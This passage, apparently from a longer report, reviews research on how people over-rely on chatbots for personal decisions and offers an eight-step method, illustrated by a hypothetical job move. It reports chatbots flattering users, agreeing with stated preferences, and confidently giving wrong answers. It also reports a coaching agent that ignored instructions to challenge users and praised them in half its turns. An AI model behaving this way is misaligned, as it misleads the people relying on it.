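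School experiments that assigned students to different kinds of help provide better evidence on design. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one in which Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school students unrestricted access to GPT‑4 while they practised maths. These students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues report that a tutoring version that guided students through the work only partly reduced the harm.

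Experienced professionals may lose skills when they rely on AI. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research suggesting that doctors who use AI during endoscopies get worse at performing them without it. Liu and colleagues class that evidence as mostly correlational.

Whether a lost skill matters depends on what the person needs it for. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing control over their life. It probably wouldn't matter much if Omar forgot how to work out a savings rate. It would be worse if he could no longer tell which of his reasons for leaving were good ones. But these experiments tested fractions and reading, so applying them to personal decisions is speculative.

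### Handing over a judgment

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested it with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In one experiment, 359 people answered seven problems, and about two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. They didn't know that it would give the right answer to some problems and confidently explain a tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall, rating their confidence at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of the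 chatbot's answers were wrong.

People consulted the chatbot on about half of the problems. When they did and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, and the tempting answer is the usual mistake. Some of the people who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same error alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the chatbot's influence, and it is still large.

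People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) explains that people became far more likely to reject bad advice when they earned money for right answers and learned immediately how they had done. But faulty advice still reduced their accuracy. Personal decisions rarely come with such feedback. Someone who leaves a job, for example, will never find out how the next year there would have gone.

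A chatbot can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animation, choosing questions that their model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 out of 100 to 76.

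People using AI said "I don't know" slightly more often when they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. In the team's third study, where they saw a reminder about the money before every question, they said it 8% of the time, up from 2%, compared with 41% without AI. AI reduced "I don't know" answers just as much when its answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as happens in many search engines.

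Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the chatbot can't be sensible delegation because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other questions has some reason to trust one about a turtle, and some newer models got most of these questions right. The experiments show how people react to a confident wrong answer that they can't check, but don't measure how often people get one.

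They may still matter more for personal decisions than for film trivia. "I don't know yet" is often the right answer to whether a partner is lying or a new manager will be fair, but a chatbot given only one side of the story can usually produce a fluent reply anyway. Among the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorted beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling.

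### Testing one's own view

If Omar decides first and then asks for objections, he can compare his answer with the chatbot's and consider which has the better reason where they disagree. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes an experiment in which one group could try to solve brain teasers before consulting ChatGPT. The idea draws on earlier research suggesting that people make better AI-assisted decisions when they commit to a view first.

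The evidence for using a chatbot to test one's views is promising but indirect. Students learned more from guided help than from unrestricted answers, and people who used AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. Neither result shows that people make better personal decisions this way. The method also fails if the chatbot simply agrees. Omar would then become more confident in his original opinion because he believed he had tested it. Cheng and colleagues found that people often called a flattering chatbot "objective", so he might not notice that it was only agreeing with him.

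Shaw and Nave accept that handing over a judgment can be the best choice when a system is reliably more accurate than the person using it. This is true of many calculations and some medical and financial facts, but not of how much security Omar should give up for work he enjoys, which depends on what he wants.

### How this differs from emotional dependence

Questions about distress could identify people who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot, since they feel bad without it. But these questions could miss many people who have handed over their judgment to a chatbot, because they may feel fine and more certain than before. Even the instrumental half of the LLM-D12 is mainly about unease and low confidence, so someone who makes bad decisions on a chatbot's advice but feels fine about them could get a low score. Identifying such people requires examining their decisions, or how they reason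 when the chatbot is unavailable.

Emotional dependence also develops over time, while a single message sent on a chatbot's advice can end a friendship. Limits on daily use therefore do little to protect people from bad advice. Someone could spend ten minutes a month with a chatbot and still let it decide whether to leave their husband.

The two harms can occur together, as they did in the most severe cases of reliance in Claude's logs. Users asked whether to shower or eat first, said they couldn't decide anything alone, and worried about running out of messages. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's support from other people had collapsed. A person in this position needs the chatbot both to make decisions and to feel all right. Severe reliance appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

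Attachment may also make bad advice harder to reject. In conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, evidence that they had done so was more common when signs of attachment were stronger. It was also more common when users treated Claude as an authority. These are correlations, and a crisis could make someone both more attached and more easily led. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that people who credit an AI with knowledge or intelligence rely on it more, but does not show that one causes the other.

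In a survey of 148 students by Kumar and colleagues, those who trusted AI more tended to want personal advice from a chatbot that behaved like a friend, while those who trusted it less preferred a standard assistant. Training a chatbot to be warm can make it less accurate and more agreeable, so the people most inclined to believe a chatbot may choose a less reliable one. Elise makes her own decisions for now. But if the chatbot she calls her partner told her that a friend was bad for her, she would have to weigh that advice against the chatbot's company, which she looks forward to every evening.

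## How to reason through a personal decision with a chatbot

Even someone with no emotional attachment to a chatbot can get a slanted answer from it, because the way people ask often reveals the answer they want. A user can reduce this risk by working through a decision in eight steps. Researchers have tested some of these steps, mostly by measuring what models write, but no published trial seems to have tested the whole sequence on people making real decisions.

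| Step | Tested or plausible? |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down one's own view | Plausible, with indirect support from a trial |
| 2. Ask a neutral question, and note what would change one's mind | Neutral questions tested on models; the note plausible |
| 3. Choose which personal facts to give | Tested on models, with mixed results |
| 4. Ask for considerations and missing facts before a verdict | Plausible; related methods tested on models |
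| 5. Put the other person's case in a chat without memory | Plausible; related methods tested on models |
| 6. Check the key facts elsewhere | Plausible |
| 7. Talk to a person | Plausible; a trial with strangers found no effect on behaviour |
| 8. Decide and close the chat | Plausible, with weak support from a trial |

Many decisions don't need all eight, and an ordinary chat may do less damage than the evidence on sycophancy suggests. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. But the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people who had no chatbot.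 Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but did not detectably widen it.

People apparently learned something from the chatbot despite its slant. But the researchers had written out the facts of each choice, whereas someone weighing a job offer has to decide which facts to give the chatbot.

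### A job in another city

Hannah, a hypothetical user, has a job offer in another city. Her partner, Ben, would have to quit his job and look for work there. These are their monthly figures after tax.

| | Stay | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah's pay | £2,900 | £3,800 |
| Ben's pay | £2,300 | £2,300 once he finds a similar job |
| Rent | −£1,100 | −£1,700 |
| Left over with both working | £4,100 | £4,400 |

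Before she opens a chatbot, Hannah writes down what she thinks (step 1). She wants to go, because the work is more interesting and the pay is better. She guesses that Ben has a 60% chance of finding a similar job after three months and a 40% chance of needing twelve. On average he would be without pay for

(0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 12) = 6.6 months.

With both of them working, the move would bring in £300 a month more, or £7,200 over two years. Moving costs £3,000, which leaves a gain of £4,200. Each month without Ben's pay takes away £2,300, so the expected result is

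£4,200 − (6.6 × £2,300) = −£10,980.

By Hannah's own estimates, the move would leave them about £11,000 worse off after two years and roughly even after five. She may still want to go, but she now knows she would be going for the work or for the long term.

The main reason to write first is that it puts Hannah's estimate of Ben's prospects on paper, where a chatbot can't change it. Writing may also give people much of the help they hope to get from a chatbot. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) examined a trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with an agent based on GPT‑4o or by answering nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, those who talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. Some doubt can be healthy, but the programme was meant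 to help people settle on a path, and the survey did that a little better for almost no money.

Writing alone also has a weakness. In *Reflection Before Action*, Tarvirdians and Hung (2025) found that people thought their unaided reflections were deeper and broader than the researchers' measure showed. *Why This and Not That?* (2026) combined the two methods by having 62 participants, each facing a big life decision, write until they had nothing to add and then talk to an agent. Writing first is also a chore, and people may skip it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier methods of making people rely less on AI often made the tools less pleasant to use.

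### Wording the question

Hannah would do better to ask, "What would make this move a good or a bad decision for us?" (step 2) than to write, "I'm convinced we should take this job." In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions and turned each into ten matching statements, such as a plain claim, a belief and a conviction. They gave all the versions to GPT‑4o, GPT‑5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the researchers' sycophancy scale, and the score rose as the user sounded more certain.

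Part of that gap is almost inevitable, since a reply can't agree with an opinion that nobody has stated. In a more informative second test, the researchers kept the statements but had the model turn each one into a question before answering. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, recommends asking questions but cautions that the prompts were artificial and the conversations only one turn long.

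Asking a neutral question is better than sounding unsure. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 everyday choices, including which job to take and whether to relocate, and made them answer yes or no. When the user said "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was better, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. "X is the better choice, maybe?" drew about 27 points more agreement than "X is the better choice, right?"

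*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) found the reverse for factual questions. Across 14 models, unsure claims swayed the models least and claims beginning "we think" swayed them most. The difference may arise because a factual question has one right answer, whereas a model can truthfully agree that either of two jobs is "maybe" better. Hannah can avoid the problem by not stating her preference.

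She should also avoid asking for reassurance. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, gave nine open models accounts of conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer in the wrong. In one set of tests, a plea for reassurance made the models side with the writer about 15 percentage points more often, while a request for an independent judgment lowered the rate by only about 4 points.

Pretending that the offer is a friend's would probably achieve little. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) proposed that stating a belief in the third person would make models less sycophantic because it distances the belief from the user. Dubois and colleagues found that sycophancy fell when models recast "I believe" as "the user believes", but telling models not to be sycophantic reduced it more.

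Hannah also notes what would change her mind. The £4,200 gain covers about 1.8 months of Ben's pay, so moving pays off financially over two years only if he starts a new job within about eight weeks. Writing this down now stops her from quietly changing the cutoff after a chatbot gives her an encouraging answer.

For step 3, she gives the chatbot the facts that would matter whoever was asking, such as the pay, the rents, Ben's occupation and the length of her contract. She leaves out her view that Ben is too cautious, because including it could make the chatbot more likely to agree with her without making its answer more accurate. She also leaves out names and employers, and asks Ben before sharing details of his working life.

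### Considerations before a verdict

Hannah next asks what a couple should consider in such a move and which facts are missing (step 4). The chatbot might raise her probation period, Ben's notice period and whether he could work remotely. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such requests with ones that ask the model to decide. For example, a user who asks "What are some options for how I could spend this evening?" instead of "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" still makes the choice.

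The researchers also analysed about 140,000 messages from 52 people who donated their chat histories. Among messages about subjective personal questions, the odds that a person asked the chatbot for a judgment or decision rose by about 40% a year. Participants underestimated how often they did this, and many disliked what they saw. The study did not test whether people decide better when they ask for options instead.

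The evidence is better on how models respond when they consider both sides. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and added a hint towards one answer. They then gave the models ten worked examples of a method that includes asking what the answer would be if the user had hinted the opposite. Without the examples, Claude Opus 4.6 was about 25 times as likely to say yes when a confident hint favoured yes as when it favoured no. With them, it was almost equally likely to say yes in either case. The method worked on most of the models, though one stayed fairly easy to sway. Hannah can borrow the idea by asking, "What would you say if I had told you I wanted to stay?" But one question is much less than ten worked examples, so she shouldn't expect the same result.

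Asking a model to reason before it answers is a weaker safeguard. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning first made models less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user liked, but helped only some models when the user objected, "I don't think that's right."

A plain instruction not to be sycophantic had mixed results in Bhalla and Gligorić's tests and made some models worse. A fuller instruction to put accuracy first worked much better on newer models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested one such instruction on eight current models in simulated conversations. It cut the share of conversations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to the user from 64% to 7%. However, in a separate set of conversations, it raised the share in which the model ignored or misrepresented the user's feelings from 5.5% to 42%. A prompt that asked for warmth as well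 as accuracy reduced sycophancy to 25% without making the model colder, but the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring, so it may do less well elsewhere. Hannah could reasonably accept a cold reply about rent, but the accuracy-only prompt is a poor choice for someone in distress.

### Chatbots that ask before they advise

Some researchers have built chatbots that draw out a person's own reasons before giving advice. Bloom, an exercise app from Stanford, has a coach called Beebo that asks about goals, past attempts and obstacles, then suggests a plan the user can change. According to Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset*, with ordinary prompting the model went off topic, gave unsolicited advice and made assumptions about the user. The team had to add one process to keep it on topic and another to choose a conversational strategy before each reply.

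*Bloom* (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 54 people to use an exercise app with or without its language-model coach. Both groups increased their activity by about the same amount, but people with the coach came to see exercise as more beneficial and achievable.

Other designs had mixed results. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) adapted its questions to each person's way of thinking about a major decision, and people wrote more integrated reflections than with an ordinary agent. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), people who used the more elaborate chatbots were less committed to their goals and less inclined to act on them.

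A user also can't assume that a chatbot will coach as instructed. Nepal and colleagues examined all 17,930 turns of the career conversations and found that the agent followed rules that are easy to check, such as a length limit. But although it was also instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Hannah will probably do better asking a chatbot for a specific list of objections than telling it to be a tough coach.

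### How one assumption reverses the answer

Suppose that while discussing the figures, Hannah lets slip, "Ben is brilliant at his job, so he'll find something straight away." The chatbot agrees that someone with his skills will be in demand, sets his time without pay to zero and reports that the move would leave them £4,200 better off. The arithmetic is correct, which makes the answer more convincing, but Hannah's compliment about Ben has improved the result by £15,180 and turned a loss into a gain.

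Models are prone to this even when a problem has a right answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), every model tested did worse on probability problems when researchers added a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed, with a reason for it.

Hannah now opens a temporary chat that doesn't use her stored memories and describes the decision as Ben might (step 5): "My partner has a job offer in another city. I earn £2,300 a month and would have to resign. What do we need to find out before we decide?" The first question in the reply is how long similar jobs take to find there. Hannah checks her notes and sees that she had guessed an average of 6.6 months. The pay and rents are the same in both chats, so the whole difference comes from how long Ben's job search is assumed to take, and she has no evidence for the more hopeful figure.

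The second chat could be slanted too, this time towards Ben. Hannah should use the two chats to find which assumption to check, rather than count them as votes.

Presenting Ben's side makes sense because flattering replies tend to leave out the other person's side, as Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments on conflicts. The evidence for starting a new chat is weaker than it looks. Pulipaka and colleagues report that 94% of the sycophantic failures they identified came after the model's first reply. But each conversation had five replies, so 80% would have come after the first even if failures were spread evenly, and the simulated users were designed to keep pressing. Still, a new chat removes Hannah's compliment to Ben and everything else she said in the first chat.

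### Facts, people and an ending

Hannah can look up rents in current listings, check her pay with a tax calculator and redo the sums in a spreadsheet. The length of Ben's job search matters most, so she asks a recruiter in the new city about it (step 6). If the recruiter estimates four months, the move leaves them £5,000 worse off over two years but £5,800 better off over five. The decision then depends partly on how long they expect to stay, which did not come up in the first chat.

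Step 7 is to talk to a person, and here that has to include Ben. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people facing a choice that affected others talked to a chatbot, talked to another participant or got no advice. They preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of advice changed what they did. The human advisers were strangers, however, and could add little beyond their opinions. Ben may know that his employer would let him work remotely. He would then lose no pay and the £4,200 gain would be real, so the flattering answer would be right even though the chatbot lacked this information.

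After they talk, Hannah and Ben decide, write down why, and note what would reopen the question, such as his employer refusing. Then she closes the chat (step 8). In the career trial, the written survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed the most were the most doubtful afterward. People who were already unsure would have hesitated more and been pressed more, so the agent may not have caused their doubt. Even so, Hannah has little to gain from returning to the chat. If she tells a chatbot that she has settled on the job, Parikh's results suggest that it will be more likely to approve, whichever option she chose.

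### Signs that the use has changed

A conversation with a chatbot can stop being reasoning even when the subject stays the same. These signs of that change are based on what is known about dependence and sycophancy. Nobody has tested them as a checklist, and a single sign may mean little.

The first is returning for reassurance on a settled question. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that because a chatbot will analyse a situation endlessly, it may encourage people to brood instead of accepting the situation or acting. If Hannah wants to ask again whether she chose well, she can reread her notes and check whether she has learned anything new since. If she hasn't, another chat will only comfort her, and she could tell Ben or a friend what she is afraid of instead. Someone who keeps checking for hours, or can't stop, should talk to a doctor or therapist, because repeated reassurance-seeking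 can be a symptom of an anxiety disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Hiding the chats is another sign, though wanting privacy is normal. Hiding them matters more when Hannah keeps them from the person they are about, or when she does it because she knows how that person would answer. She could start by telling Ben the main point of one conversation. This advice does not apply to someone with a controlling or violent partner, who may need to keep the chats secret and can contact a domestic abuse service.

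If Hannah's sessions are getting longer at night, she can set a time to stop, leave her phone outside the bedroom and save the question for the next day. Few decisions have to be made before morning, and tiredness makes it harder to spot a bad assumption. If someone sleeps very little for several nights and has unusual energy, racing thoughts or beliefs that alarm other people, that is a reason to get medical help promptly and to stop discussing those beliefs with the chatbot.

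The hardest sign to notice is preferring the chatbot because it agrees with you. Hannah could look through her last 20 personal questions to the chatbot and count how often she asked for a verdict. She could also discuss her current question with the friend most likely to object. If she avoids that friend, or starts new chats until one supports her, she should wait to decide until she has heard the objection from a person.

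Some matters should go to a professional from the start. People should ask a doctor or pharmacist before stopping or reducing a medicine, and should see a clinician if distress is interfering with their sleep, work or eating, or if they feel unable to cope without the chatbot. Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm should set aside the decision they were working on and contact a crisis service, such as 988 in the US or Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK. If someone is in immediate danger, they or someone with them should call the emergency services.
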